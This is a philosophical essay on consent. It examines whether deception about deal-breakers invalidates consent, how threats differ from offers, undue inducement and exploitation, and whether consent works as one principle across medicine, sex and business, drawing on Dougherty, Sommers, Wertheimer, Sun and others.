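Unlike someone who skips the small print, someone whose business partner lies to him has no chance to read the truth. American courts have said for well over a century that consent obtained by fraud is not consent, but they don't always apply that rule. In 1888 a New York court held that John De Leon had kidnapped a young woman by tricking her into boarding a steamship to Panama. He had promised her work as a governess but meant to put her in a brothel. Two years later, another New York court heard the case of a young man who had boarded a ship to Mexico expecting to earn $35 a month on the railway. The job paid one Mexican dollar. The judges called this "a shabby trick, but not a crime". Sommers, in *Commonsense Consent* (2020), uses such cases to show how inconsistent the law is.

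The woman was wrong about what work she would do, and the man only about the pay. But he wouldn't have boarded the ship either if he had known the truth. Philosophers disagree about whether that is enough to undo consent, and have debated it mostly in connection with sex.

### Lies about a deal-breaker

Dougherty (2013), in *Sex, Lies, and Consent*, attacks what he calls the Lenient Thesis. This is the common view that it is only a minor wrong to get someone into bed by lying about things like one's job, natural hair colour or romantic intentions. His argument is short:

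1. It is seriously wrong to have sex with someone without her valid consent.
2. Someone who is deceived into sex has not validly consented to it.
3. So deceiving someone into sex is seriously wrong.

A lie undoes consent only if it conceals a *deal-breaker*, a fact that would have made the other person unwilling, all things considered. If a man pretends to like a stranger's umbrella to start a conversation and they later have sex, his lie doesn't undo her consent unless knowing his real opinion of the umbrella would have changed her mind.

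To defend the first premise, Dougherty considers a carer who has sex with a comatose patient and makes sure that she suffers no injury and never finds out. We wouldn't think better of the carer if we learned that such assaults rarely come to light, which counts against Wertheimer's view that the seriousness of a sexual wrong depends largely on the harm it is likely to cause. The better explanation of its seriousness is that people have a right to control who has sexual contact with them, and that this control matters enormously to them. Harm can make the wrong worse, but the act is seriously wrong without it.

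The second premise is more controversial. Dougherty imagines Victoria, a hippie who makes clear that she wants to sleep only with someone who shares her love of peace and nature. Chloe has served as a soldier and likes animals only for food or hunting. She tells Victoria that she was in a war zone as a humanitarian and that she loves petting animals, and they have sex.

A defender of the Lenient Thesis will say that Victoria consented because she was right about the essentials. She knew that she was having sex and that it was with the woman in front of her. A woman who mistakes a stranger in a dark bedroom for her lover is wrong about something essential, so she doesn't consent.

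People disagree about whether some facts are essential, such as that an activist's boyfriend is really an undercover policeman, or that a man has lied about his religion. Dougherty thinks they are really disagreeing about which reasons for refusing sex are good ones, and that each person decides this for herself. Even a partner's identity isn't always essential. In another of his examples, a man in bed with his boyfriend and a third man briefly confuses the two, but he is happy to have sex with either, so his mistake makes no difference. If each person decides what is essential to her, the obvious test is whether the truth would have changed her decision, and by that test Victoria didn't consent.

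He also offers a nonsexual comparison. Aisha wants to leave her dog in Dougherty's flat. She knows he loathes Chihuahuas, so she tells him the dog is a Great Dane, and he gives her the key. When he comes home to a Chihuahua, she can't defend herself by saying he agreed to let in her dog.

Finally, he argues that people waive only the rights they intend to waive. These intentions have unstated limits. For example, someone who lets a friend bring a dog round doesn't intend to let them bring a rabid one.

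This last argument leads to an odd result. Suppose Courtney lets Candace store some antique skis in Courtney's basement. Neither knows that the skis once belonged to Stalin, and Courtney would have refused if she had known. On Dougherty's account, Courtney has not validly consented. He says Candace seems innocent only because she has an excellent excuse. He argues that if Candace had known about Stalin and kept quiet, we would say she lacked Courtney's consent, and whether Courtney consents can't depend on what Candace knows.

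But what Candace knows might matter. In his later work on medical consent, Dougherty argues that you can't rely on someone's agreement if you got it by failing in a duty to help them decide. If Candace knows about Stalin and knows what Courtney thinks of dictators, she arguably has a duty to tell Courtney, but she has no such duty if she has never heard the story. We can therefore hold that lies invalidate consent without holding that ignorance of an important fact always does. This also fits Manson's view that the Scottish syringe wronged nobody, even though the patient would have refused it. Dougherty's case against Chloe still stands, since he says that his other two arguments don't depend on the one about intentions.

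### Does every small lie become a grave wrong?

Many people will think this argument proves too much. If a woman has a rule against sleeping with men over 30, and a man of 31 gets her to sleep with him by saying he is 29, Dougherty seems to put him in the same category as the carer. Dougherty does say that, if everyone gave up the Lenient Thesis, deceiving someone into sex would be roughly comparable, morally, to sex with an unconscious person.

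Dougherty replies that most flattery and exaggeration doesn't hide a deal-breaker, so it leaves consent intact. He adds that an act can be wrong without being blameworthy, and that someone who couldn't have known what mattered to a partner has a full excuse. A man who will sleep only with people born under Pisces may have to say so himself, because nobody would think to ask. A liar has less of an excuse, because it is hard to know why another person wants to have sex, and he risks his lie being one of the reasons. Dougherty also answers our intuition that such lies are trivial by pointing out that earlier generations had confident intuitions about sex that now look terrible.

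The Lenient Thesis looks bad in some real cases. Sommers describes Mischele Lewis, a New Jersey nurse who was engaged to a man and pregnant by him when she looked in his wallet and discovered his real name. He had also lied about his job and his past, and he had been to prison for bigamy. She wanted prosecutors to charge him with a sex crime, but New Jersey, like most states, did not treat what he had done as sexual assault.

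In *Consent and deception*, Jubb (2017) objects that Dougherty's reasoning applies far beyond sex. If it is right, all deception about deal-breakers invalidates consent, yet people constantly use small deceptions to get along. Suppose a guest dislikes a woman's cooking but tells her that he loves it, and she would never have him to dinner if she knew the truth. By Dougherty's reasoning, he is trespassing in her dining room. Jubb thinks we should distinguish serious deceptions from minor ones, both in sex and elsewhere.

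If Dougherty says that the dinner guest is trespassing but only trivially, he has to explain why lies that lead to sex can't also vary in seriousness. On his own account, how wrong it is to violate a right depends on how much it matters to people that nobody does the thing against their will. Almost everyone cares immensely that nobody has sex with them while they are unconscious. The woman with the rule about age may care much less about that rule, which may be only just enough to make her refuse. According to Sommers, Manson similarly distinguishes very strong deal-breakers, which defeat consent, from weak ones, which don't. It seems better to let the seriousness of the wrong vary with how strongly the person would have objected. We could then still condemn Chloe, who knew exactly how Victoria felt, and Lewis's fiancé, but we would have to give up the claim that all sex without valid consent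 is seriously wrong.

Tilton and Jenkins Ichikawa, in *Not What I Agreed To*, explain the difference in another way. They think a deceived person's consent can be valid but be consent to something else. What she has agreed to depends partly on the conventions that give words their meaning. If a man secretly removes his condom, his partner has not agreed to the sex that follows, but she has if he only told her a white lie over dinner.

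This view is attractive because it condemns secret condom removal without making every flatterer a criminal. But suppose one woman insists on a condom and her partner secretly takes it off, while another agrees to sex without one because her partner falsely says he has had a vasectomy. Both women were trying to avoid pregnancy, and both men exposed them to it through deception. The first woman didn't agree to the physical act that took place, whereas the second arguably did and was wrong only about what it might lead to. A court might have good reason to distinguish the two cases, since criminal laws need boundaries that people can recognise in advance, but it is much harder to believe that the second man did something less serious to his partner.

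### What ordinary people say

Sommers gave American adults short stories in which one person lies about a known deal-breaker and the other agrees. In one story, Ellen refuses to sleep with married men, Frank falsely tells her he isn't married, and she sleeps with him. Participants rated how much the deceived person had consented, on a scale from 0 ("not at all") to 100 ("very much").

| The lie | Participants | Average rating |
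|---|---|---|
| Frank says that he isn't married | 100 | 77 |
| A surgeon says that insurance will cover an operation | 97 | 67 |
| Police looking for guns say that they are looking for drugs | 58 | 82 |
| A researcher misstates the purpose of a study | 51 | 73 |
| A seller says that a house has no termites | 48 | 73 |
| A man hides that he has HIV, and infects his partner | 52 | 49 |

Only 12% of participants rated Ellen's consent below 50, and 32% gave it the full 100. For the operation, 66% of ratings were above the midpoint. Participants still rated Frank's behaviour 85 out of 100 for wrongness on average and found him very unlikeable. A nationally representative sample of about 250 people gave similar answers to the first five stories.

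Perhaps they took "Did she consent?" to mean only "Did she say yes?" To test this, Sommers had 111 people read one of two stories in which a woman agrees to sex. In one, the man lies about being married. In the other, he threatens to reveal her embarrassing secret unless she sleeps with him. Another group had rated the lie and the threat as about equally wrong. Participants rated consent at 76 for the woman who was lied to and 31 for the woman who was threatened. Many explained that the first woman could have refused, while the second had no choice.

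In another experiment, a patient tells her surgeon that he may fix her bunion while she is under anaesthetic for something else, but only if her insurance covers it. In one version, he truthfully says it doesn't, she refuses, and he operates anyway. In the other, he falsely says it does, and she agrees. Participants rated her consent at 8 on average when she refused and 42 when he lied, and they wanted less punishment for the operation itself when he lied. Sommers concludes that people give moral weight to agreement obtained by deception.

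That is true, but they don't seem to give it full weight, since forty-two is below the midpoint. Sommers also told participants that battery means intentionally touching someone without authorisation, and asked how they would vote on a jury. Of those who read about the lie, 60% said the surgeon had committed battery, compared with 69% of those who read about the open refusal, and the difference was not statistically significant. It is hard to believe both that a surgeon touched a patient without authorisation and that she validly consented, so the word "consent" may be causing some of the leniency.

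People also think some lies undermine consent more than others. In a study where 152 participants each read one of three stories, they rated a woman's consent at 26 when her boyfriend's twin impersonated him in bed, 46 when her partner lied about having HIV, and 79 when her partner lied about being married. Sommers suggests that people think a lie defeats consent if it concerns the essence of the activity. In *Commonsense Consent and Action Representation*, Sommers (2023) looked for a way to identify that essence without asking about consent. One linguistic test of how people think about actions predicted their judgements of consent, but another didn't.

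Demaree-Cotton and Sommers (2021), in *Autonomy and the Folk Concept of Valid Consent*, found that laypeople think valid consent requires the capacity to make autonomous decisions, but doesn't require using it. This fits the earlier results, since Frank's lie doesn't reduce Ellen's ability to decide, while a man who gets a woman very drunk does reduce hers.

Sommers's findings weaken two of Dougherty's arguments. He blames the Lenient Thesis on old-fashioned moralism about sex, yet people are about as lenient about termites. He also expects everyone to agree about the Chihuahua, but many of Sommers's participants might well say that he consented to it. They could still think that Aisha had no right to bring it in, which is the question that matters. The findings don't show that deceived people really do consent, since a majority can be wrong about what people owe each other, and Sommers doesn't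 claim otherwise.

### Threats, warnings and offers

Deception affects what a person knows, while pressure affects her options. Under Wertheimer's test, the other person is coercing her if he will respond to her refusal by making her seriously worse off than she is, or should be.

A robber who says "your money or your life" clearly passes this test, because his victim has both when they meet and will lose one whatever the victim chooses.

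A surgeon may tell a man with a gangrenous foot that he will die unless he lets her amputate. This is a warning rather than a threat, because if he refuses, she leaves him as he was and the gangrene kills him. If she says she will withhold his painkillers unless he agrees, she is threatening him. He doesn't have the painkillers yet, so refusing wouldn't make him worse off than he is now, but it would leave him worse off than he should be.

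Whether an employer's proposal is a threat or an offer often depends on what the employee is entitled to. A manager who says he will sack a clerk unless she sleeps with him is threatening to take away a job she already has. If he says he will promote her in return for sex, and she has already earned the promotion, he is threatening to withhold what he owes her. If she hasn't earned it, he is making a corrupt offer, and she may reasonably wonder what he will do if she says no.

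A recruiter for a medical trial usually makes an ordinary offer, since a patient who declines gets the treatment he would have had anyway. Dougherty contrasts this with an officer who has unjustly arrested a protester and threatens to imprison him unless he takes part in a study.

The words "or should be" make the test more accurate but harder to use. Two people who disagree about whether a firm may dismiss its staff at will are also going to disagree about whether a threat of dismissal is coercive. They first have to decide what the firm owes its staff, which the definition of coercion doesn't settle.

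The word "seriously" is also a problem. Suppose a doctor threatens a patient with slight pain unless he agrees to a procedure. Refusing wouldn't leave him much worse off, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people in medicine would still treat his consent as invalid. They seem right to, since a doctor shouldn't use even slight pain to get consent.

Patients sometimes feel threatened when nobody has threatened them. A man whose doctor invites him to join her study may worry that she will take worse care of him if he declines. If she has encouraged the worry, his consent is invalid. The case is harder if the worry is groundless, because he can't know that it is. A simple remedy is to have somebody else invite him.

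It can also matter who makes the threat. Suppose a man offers his brother a kidney because his family will disown him if he doesn't. Dougherty's principle about duties explains why a person who threatens someone, or gives him a sedative that makes him careless about risks, can't rely on the resulting agreement. But the surgeon who would remove the kidney hasn't threatened anyone. She still shouldn't operate if she finds out about the family's threat, so we also have to ask whether the donor was in a fit position to decide, whoever put him there. If she had no way of finding out, she has an excuse for operating.

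### Offers that are too tempting

Ethics committees often worry about *undue inducement*, an offer so attractive that it clouds a person's judgement. The usual examples are a large sum of cash or airline tickets in return for a kidney or for joining a risky study. The committees fear that the person will think only about the money and stop considering the risks. They don't object to an offer just because it is too good for a sensible person to refuse, since people accept excellent offers every day without anyone objecting.

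Philosophers who have examined whether payment undermines consent tend to be less worried than ethics committees, because people lose the ability to reason properly less often than committees fear. A student who is offered £3,000 to test a new drug may read the list of side effects carefully and decide that the money is worth it. The payment influences his decision, just as a salary influences anyone who takes a dangerous job.

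If a recruiter suspects that a volunteer isn't thinking clearly, she can ask him to explain the risks and give him a few days to reconsider. This is better than cutting the payment, which would leave careful volunteers taking the same risks for less money.

### When there is no decent alternative

Suppose a poor man is dying of a disease that an expensive drug could cure. He can get the drug free, but only by joining a risky and unpleasant trial. Nobody has threatened him, but some people think his consent is involuntary because his only alternative is death, as it was for the robbery victim.

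A rich woman with the same disease can buy the drug. It has horrible side effects, but nothing else works, so her only alternative is also death. If a lack of decent alternatives invalidates his consent, it also invalidates hers, and it would be wrong for her doctor to give her the drug, which can't be right. We have to find a relevant difference between the two patients or accept that he can consent too.

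Illness limits her options while poverty limits his, and his poverty may be unjust. But unjust circumstances don't generally stop people from consenting to help they need. After the 2010 earthquake in Haiti, American military doctors amputated crushed legs to save people's lives. Builders who ignored safety rules may have caused some of the injuries, and American interference in Haitian politics may have helped them get away with it. The doctors were still right to operate on people who agreed, and it would have been cruel to refuse because the victims had suffered an injustice.

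Franklin Miller and Wertheimer suggest instead that a lack of options invalidates consent only when the proposal itself unfairly reduces them. The robber takes away the option of keeping both money and life. The poor man's trial recruiter and the rich woman's doctor each give the patient a new option, so both patients can consent.

This is the best of the proposed solutions, provided that we look beyond the moment of the offer. If the company running the trial had priced the drug out of the man's reach to fill the trial, it would have removed one of his options before offering the other. If a public hospital owed him the drug but gave it only to people who joined the trial, its offer would be a threat by Wertheimer's test, because refusing would leave him worse off than he should be.

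Some philosophers think that having no decent alternative makes a choice somewhat less voluntary, even when it isn't coercion. If the researchers gave the man the drug whether or not he joined the trial, he would seem freer to decide about joining, which is a good reason to give it to him if they can afford to. It may also explain why his case is more troubling than the rich woman's. She endures the side effects for her own sake, while many of the risks he takes are for the benefit of future patients and the company. But if the researchers can't afford to give him the drug, turning him down to protect his freedom leaves him to die of the disease.

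### Bad bargains that help both sides

The same problem arises at work. Suppose a woman in a poor country sews shirts for twelve hours a day in a hot factory. The manager told her honestly about the hours and the pay, and nobody threatened her. She took the job because the only other work she could find was on a farm that paid half as much. The company makes a large profit from her shirts. Critics call the factory a sweatshop and say the company *exploits* her, meaning it takes unfair advantage of her poverty. But she agreed to the job, and both she and the company are better off.

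A defender of the company can say that she knows her own circumstances better than foreign campaigners do. If the campaigners get the factory closed, she will have to go back to the farm. It also seems strange to condemn a company that gives her a better job than she had but not the companies that have given her nothing.

Her choice is good evidence that the factory is better than the farm, but not that the wage is fair. Suppose a driver is stuck in a snowdrift, and a farmer with a tractor offers to pull him out for £2,000. If the driver might freeze to death, the farmer has a duty to help him, so demanding £2,000 is a threat. If the driver faces only an uncomfortable night in the car, the farmer is making an offer. The driver may accept it gladly, but the farmer has still behaved badly by taking advantage of his lack of alternatives to charge so much.

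This also helps with the companies that have never hired her. Someone may be free not to start a relationship and yet owe the other person something once he does, just as a man who chooses to keep a dog has to feed it. A company may not have to open a factory in her town, but if it does, it may owe decent terms to the people who work there.

The defender is still right that an unfair job can be better for a worker than no job. The critics' argument therefore supports asking the company to pay more, but it supports closing the factory only if something better will replace it. Whether higher wages would cause some workers to lose their jobs depends on the company's profits and competitors, so we can't work it out by thinking about consent.

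If the woman's consent is valid, she can't complain that the company made her work there against her will. But she can still complain about the wage, just as a homeowner who lets a plumber open up her wall can complain about bad plumbing. She has also agreed only to the job the manager described, so if he locks the fire exits without telling her, he can't answer her complaint by pointing out that she was glad to be hired.

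## Is consent one moral principle or several?

A seller can usually hold a buyer to an agreement that the buyer regrets, but a surgeon can't hold a patient to one. Perhaps a single principle gives different results in the two fields, or perhaps consent matters for a different reason in each. To decide between these views, we have to ask why anyone needs another person's consent.

### Seven reasons for requiring consent

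Writers on medicine have offered seven main reasons, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes cases that cause trouble for each of them.

The simplest reason for requiring consent is *protection*. Patients usually know their own lives better than their doctors do, and care more about how those lives go, so they are safer if nobody can treat them without asking. But some patients knowingly risk their health, as Jehovah's Witnesses do when they refuse blood transfusions on religious grounds. If consent existed only to protect health, a doctor could transfuse a Witness by force whenever she was sure he needed the blood. Law and medical ethics both forbid this.

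Doctors who force blood on a Jehovah's Witness wrong him even if they do him no spiritual harm. Some Witnesses believe only that they must refuse blood, not that they would suffer spiritually if someone forced it on them. A man who believes this could leave hospital alive and with a clear conscience after a forced transfusion.

*Autonomy* explains this more easily, because the Witness has made a decision about his own life and the doctors have overridden it. It is less able to explain why doctors must respect the refusal of the patient who turns down urgent surgery because of a misunderstanding. His refusal isn't autonomous, since he doesn't know what he is refusing. The philosopher David Enoch suggests a sense of autonomy in which a person has the final say over certain matters even when he is badly informed. This gives the right answer, but it doesn't settle which matters those are. A patient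 has the final say about whether surgeons cut him open, but not about whether he goes to the top of the waiting list for a liver.

Autonomy also fails to explain why some violations are much worse than others. A doctor who examines a man's testicles for cancer without his permission wrongs him very seriously. If she looks carefully at a mole on his cheek from across her desk, she may not need his permission. Yet neither examination stops him from doing anything he had planned.

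Consent may also *prevent abuse*, such as assault, deceit and coercion. For assault, this explanation is circular. A safe operation on an unwilling man counts as assault only because he hasn't consented, so preventing assault can't be the reason he must consent. The explanation works better for lies and threats, which are wrong even when consent isn't at issue. But it doesn't cover honest failures. A doctor who has explained a risk well, and notices that her patient still hasn't understood it, should try again even though nobody has deceived him.

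Other writers appeal to *trust*. If doctors treated people without asking, patients would stay away from hospitals and refuse to join trials. That explains why a forced examination is serious even if it does no physical harm, since news of it would frighten other patients. But a doctor who is tempted to drug a patient secretly shouldn't have to work out whether anyone could detect the drug before she knows whether it would be wrong. And she would wrong the patient himself, not only the future patients who might lose confidence in her. On another version of this view, a doctor must honour the trust her patient has already placed in her. This covers secret violations, but not violations by strangers, whom the victim never trusted.

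On the *self-ownership* view, which has its roots in John Locke, a person owns her body roughly as she owns her car. This view handles the undiscovered violation well, because borrowing a car without permission is wrong even if the owner never notices. It has more difficulty with the testicles and the mole, since the man owns both. A defender can rightly point out that some trespasses are worse than others, but ownership can't explain why walking into someone's bedroom is worse than walking into her front garden, because she owns both. Ownership also doesn't explain why doctors have to disclose risks, since people who ask to borrow a ladder don't usually have to explain the dangers of lending it.

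*Non-domination* is the idea that nobody should live under another person's arbitrary control. Patients depend heavily on their doctors and know much less than they do, so the right to refuse gives patients some power. Non-domination also helps explain why people can leave a clinical trial they freely joined. But patients would still be entitled to refuse surgery in a hospital that supervised its doctors so closely that none of them could mistreat a patient and get away with it. Someone who bases consent on non-domination could reply that the supervisors would then have arbitrary control. If the supervisors are careful and fair, though, the complaint seems to be simply that patients should decide for themselves.

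The last reason is *personal integrity*, which concerns our special relationship to our bodies. Gerald Dworkin wrote that he could move out of a house his architect had spoiled, but "I cannot move from my body." Judith Thomson observed that touching an unwilling person is worse than touching his shoes, though touching his shoes is slightly wrong even when he isn't wearing them. If violations get worse as they get closer to the person, that explains why the intimate examination is worse than the glance at the mole. But this view doesn't explain why some parts of the body are closer to the person than others. It is also unclear what the view implies about a doctor who cures an unwilling patient with a magic wand, without touching him.

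Each of these reasons fails in some cases, but the cases differ, so we don't have to choose one reason and reject the rest. Strapping down a patient who has refused a dangerous operation would be wrong for almost all of them, which may be why even critics of informed consent usually accept that doctors mustn't do it. Fewer of the reasons count against failing to mention a remote risk, and people disagree about that much more.

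### Being guided by someone's consent

Most of these reasons concern the interests of the person who gives consent. Healey argues that consent also matters because of how it lets two people treat each other.

Healey calls the usual picture of consent the Gate Opener Model. On this model, consent mainly serves a person's interest in controlling whether others may enter certain areas of her life. He objects with a story in which Mary can raise a barrier against her husband, Ted. Because one might think she still lacks control over whether Ted *wrongs* her, Healey also lets her make sex with her permissible or impermissible as she chooses. Mary now has both kinds of control, but Ted still pays attention only to the barrier, and something is still badly wrong with her marriage.

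Ted and Mary lack a shared understanding. To have one, Ted would have to let Mary's consent guide him, both of them would have to believe that he does, and each would have to believe that the other believes it. Healey compares this to friendship. Two people who always treat each other well but constantly suspect each other's motives don't have a very good friendship. Shared understanding can matter in small transactions too. If Carla wants to borrow a book that Dan's mother gave him, he would like her to ask, and it isn't enough that he could have locked the book away.

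A defender of the Gate Opener Model can say that Ted is disrespectful, but that this is a separate complaint from a lack of consent. Healey replies that Ted can only stop being disrespectful by letting Mary's consent guide him. If so, avoiding this kind of disrespect is one reason to have rules about consent. This reply seems right, but it doesn't show that valid consent requires shared understanding, and Healey doesn't claim that it does. He concludes only that consent should be public, meaning that both people can observe it and know that they both can. He compares it to a traffic light that one driver controls and both drivers can see.

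Shared understanding is probably not the main reason consent matters. When a stranger attacks a woman, her complaint is not that he has spoiled the chance of a valuable relationship. Shared understanding explains more about consent in couples and friendships, and perhaps something about patients, who may care whether a surgeon they have just met is guided by their wishes. Healey accepts that it may explain little about impersonal business deals, and thinks consent probably serves different values in different settings.

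### Three fields compared

The rules for consent also differ between fields. In the table, "business" mainly means ordinary sales and contracts.

| | Medicine | Sex | Business |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Duty to disclose** | The doctor must volunteer material risks and reasonable alternatives | Lying about a deal-breaker is wrong, but people expect partners to volunteer little | Fraud is illegal, but a seller usually needn't volunteer everything relevant |
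| **Need for understanding** | The patient must know roughly what will happen, and writers dispute how much more | Each person must know what act they are agreeing to | Terms can bind a customer who hasn't read them |
| **Revocability** | The patient can withdraw before or during treatment | Either person can withdraw at any moment | A sale or contract usually binds, though Europeans can withdraw permission to use their data |
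| **Effect of silence** | It counts where a convention gives it meaning, as when a patient holds out her arm | It is weak evidence, and some laws forbid courts to infer consent from it alone | It seldom accepts an offer, but keeping the goods may accept the terms in the box |
| **Who bears the risk of error** | Mostly the doctor, who has to explain and check | Mostly the person who goes ahead, who should find out first | Mostly the speaker, whom courts hold to the reasonable meaning of his words |
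| **Effect of unequal power** | It is a reason for strict rules, because patients depend on doctors | It can invalidate a yes, and some feminists think it often does | Courts tolerate much hard bargaining, but regulators distrust employees' consent to monitoring |

In *Can medical consent teach us something about sexual consent?* (Blog of the APA, 2023), the philosopher Megan Kitts is troubled by the difference in disclosure between medicine and sex. Two people who meet at a party can go home together and have sex after telling each other almost nothing. Kitts rejects the explanation that doctors have professional duties to inform people, while sexual partners don't. She describes Jim, who agrees to have "sex" with Martha but believes that sex means someone holding his left index finger. Martha has no way of knowing this, and has penetrative sex with him. Kitts thinks that Jim's consent is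 invalid even though Martha has failed in no duty, so a difference in duties can't explain why the standards for valid consent should differ. She would raise the standard for sex, so that people at least know about the act and its risks and benefits.

Jim's case doesn't support such a large change. He doesn't know what act he is agreeing to, and even Bromwich and Millum's undemanding account in *Understanding, Communication, and Consent* requires him to know that. A patient who knew as little about his operation couldn't consent to it either. The simplest explanation of why surgeons have to disclose more than sexual partners do is that a surgeon knows a great deal about an operation that her patient doesn't, while most adults already know what sex is. When one partner does know something important that the other can't easily discover, such as that he has an infection, it seems he ought to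 mention it. Car buyers are somewhere in between, since they can hire a mechanic.

The difference in who bears the risk of error may also come less from what consent is than from how sure we have to be that someone has given it. According to Philosophy of Consent's *Summary of 'The Epistemology of Consent' by Alexander Guerrero* (2019), Guerrero thinks philosophers often confuse these two questions, especially in debates about affirmative consent. A shop that misunderstands an order can refund the customer, but nobody can undo unwanted sex or an unwanted operation, so it is reasonable to demand better evidence of consent before going ahead with either.

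### Changing one's mind

In both business and medicine, people can end a permission but can't undo a finished transfer. A woman who has sold her car can't demand it back, but she usually could if she had only lent it to a friend. Similarly, a patient can stop an operation, but a kidney donor can't reclaim the kidney once it is inside someone else. The contrast between a binding sale and an operation that the patient can stop is therefore less sharp than it looks, because only the sale is finished.

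A clearer difference appears before the transfer. If the woman agrees on Monday to sell her car on Friday and changes her mind on Wednesday, she still owes the buyer the car or some compensation. A patient who signs a consent form on Monday isn't obliged to go through with the operation on Friday.

Part of the explanation is that the car seller has made a promise and the patient hasn't. *Consent Does Not Require Communication* (Alexander, Hurd and Westen, 2016) also distinguishes promising from consenting, arguing that only promises have to be communicated. But the distinction doesn't explain why the patient can't *promise* to go through with the operation even if she later objects.

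In *Can Consent Be Irrevocable?*, Sun (2025) offers an explanation. She discusses a video in which a woman called Jessica stands at the edge of a cliff, ready to jump on a rope swing. Jessica is terrified and repeatedly tells her boyfriend, Clayton, not to push her. He pushes her and laughs. Jessica later said in an interview that she had told him earlier that day to push her if she couldn't jump, and that she was glad he pushed her.

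Sun thinks that Clayton still wronged Jessica, even though she was glad afterwards. Similarly, if a surgeon repairs a patient's broken nose and also improves its shape after the patient told him not to, he wrongs the patient even if the patient loves his new nose.

Jessica's earlier instructions are harder to dismiss, because she gave them to overrule her own fear. Dougherty argued in 2014 that a refusal may not count if the person isn't in a sound state of mind. He imagines a patient who agrees to surgery without anaesthetic and then, in pain and panic, begs the surgeon to stop. He thinks the surgeon is allowed to carry on. Sun replies with the case of a woman who agrees to sex knowing she will be afraid, and then finds she is too afraid to go through with it. If her partner ignores her, he rapes her, and the rape seems worse the more frightened she is.

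This is a strong reply, because if consent protected only autonomy, the calm decision should count for more than the frightened one, since it probably fits the woman's values better. Sun concludes that consent also protects *bodily integrity*, which concerns how a person experiences her body at that moment. Bodily integrity gives even people who can't make autonomous decisions, such as small children, some claim to control what happens to their bodies. It also explains why, if a woman with advanced dementia now wants to live, doctors shouldn't let her die because she once signed a refusal of treatment.

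Sun doesn't think bodily integrity always takes priority. Suppose a woman asks her family to put her in hospital if she ever becomes suicidal, but begs them not to when it happens. Sun thinks they should go ahead but can appropriately feel guilty, because they are acting without her consent. The same could be true of Dougherty's surgeon if stopping halfway would kill the patient. Dougherty and Sun might then agree about what the surgeon should do, and disagree only about whether the patient has a complaint.

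People can give away property irrevocably, so Sun doubts that a single theory could cover both property and the body. But her distinction doesn't match the usual division between medicine and business, because some business agreements concern the body too. A surrogate mother may sign a contract to hand over the baby and then find that she can't bear to. According to the encyclopedia, one reason for not enforcing such contracts is to protect her sense of herself as a person. A patient buying glasses, by contrast, is making an ordinary purchase of property.

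### The misheard yes

Suppose a woman tells a man that she wants to have sex with him. He mishears this as a refusal and goes ahead anyway. A bystander knows what each of them said and thought. It seems the bystander should stop the man, even though the woman has consented.

Now suppose a doctor offers a patient a beneficial treatment. The patient accepts, but the doctor mishears this as a refusal and treats him anyway. It is much less clear that a bystander should interfere.

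Alexander (2014), in *The Ontology of Consent*, defends the mental account, according to which signs of consent affect only blame. He can therefore condemn both the man and the doctor for doing what they believed to be a grave wrong. But he has trouble explaining why the bystander should treat the two differently, because the woman and the patient have both waived their objections.

The encyclopedia's explanation is that sex loses its point when the people involved have such mismatched attitudes, while medical treatment doesn't. Another possible explanation is that a man who carries on after hearing what he takes to be a no will probably ignore a real one. Israel (2024), in *Caring for Valid Sexual Consent*, argues that consent is valid only if the person giving it can justifiably trust the other to keep within its limits. The woman would have good reason to stop trusting the man if she knew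 what he was thinking. But the patient would have the same reason to stop trusting his doctor, who has also shown that he ignores refusals.

The more important difference may be that if the bystander stops the doctor from giving an urgent injection, the patient loses a cure he wanted. If the doctor were instead about to perform an intimate examination that another doctor could do just as well tomorrow, the bystander probably should stop him. So the contrast between sex and medicine depends partly on urgency and intimacy.

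If the injection works, the patient gets most of what he wanted, whatever the doctor thought he had heard. The woman presumably wanted sex with someone who cared whether she agreed, and this man doesn't. Healey's theory explains this kind of case best, and the case is good evidence that consent has a role between lovers that it doesn't need to have between doctors and patients.

### If there is only one principle

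The argument for a single principle is that consent has the same effect in every field, and makes permissible an act that would otherwise wrong someone. If a kind of consent is enough in one field but not in another, we should be able to explain why. If we can't, people in one of the two fields are making a mistake.

Treating consent as one principle can threaten practices that most people accept. Followers of Locke say that people tacitly consent to a government by living under it. No ethics committee would accept that people tacitly consent to a medical trial by living near the hospital that runs it. If the same principle covers governments and medical trials, either tacit consent doesn't make governments legitimate or the committees are too strict. Governments also tax people's incomes without asking each of them. If the same principle covers money and organs, either taxation is wrong,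 as Robert Nozick thought, or a "kidney tax", which would take people's kidneys without their consent, might be acceptable.

Kitts uses this kind of argument to criticise how people agree to sex. McJunkin (2026) compares sexual consent with the law of causation, under which people aren't responsible for the results of choices they make because of force, fraud or mental impairment. He asks whether rape law leaves out something about autonomy that causation law includes.

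One could also argue in the opposite direction, that consent in medicine should be more like consent in business. Miller and Wertheimer, in *The Fair Transaction Model of Informed Consent*, think consent should be fair to both sides, and they reject the view that it must be an autonomous authorisation to be valid. A researcher needs to know when she can rely on a participant's agreement, and her responsibility for what the participant understands is limited. As PRIM&R's *From the Director Informed Consent Fair Transaction and Fond Remembrance* explains, consent can be valid under their model without comprehension.

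These arguments are useful because they make us look for the reasons behind our habits. But one principle can make different demands in different situations, so the arguments need more support if they assume otherwise. The same duty to drive safely lets us drive fast on an empty motorway but not outside a school. To show that trials and governments, or surgery and sex, need the same kind of consent, we would have to show that they are alike in the ways that matter.

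### If there are several

On the opposing view, consent has a different purpose in each field. In medicine, it gives patients continuing control over their bodies, so they can change their minds. In business, its purpose may be fairness, or sparing people exhausting explanations, so customers don't have to read everything they sign. In sex, its purpose includes some harmony between people's attitudes, so the bystander should step in.

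This explains the misheard yes, and it means we don't have to condemn ordinary sales for falling short of the standards for surgery. It may also explain why theorists disagree so much. Keiser notes that some started from political authority and others from rape law. If consent has several purposes, each theorist may have described one of them correctly.

Some agreements belong to more than one field. A man who buys a facelift is both a customer and a patient. If each field had its own principle of consent, we would have to decide which of these he really was before we knew what the surgeon owed him. In practice, we can easily work out what they owe each other by looking at what each part of the agreement concerns, without classifying the whole agreement. The man may have to pay a cancellation fee if he pulls out, as a customer would, but the surgeon has to explain the risks and can't force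 him to have the operation.

If each field's practices determine the point of consent in that field, we can never use that point to criticise the practices. Someone in 1950 could have defended telling patients little by saying that the point of consent in medicine was to let patients show confidence in their doctors.

### One power with varying conditions

The middle view is that consent is a single power to release someone from a duty, but that the conditions for using it vary. Wertheimer's approach in *Consent to Sexual Relations* is compatible with this view, because he sets out to develop general principles of valid consent without assuming that we already know what they require.

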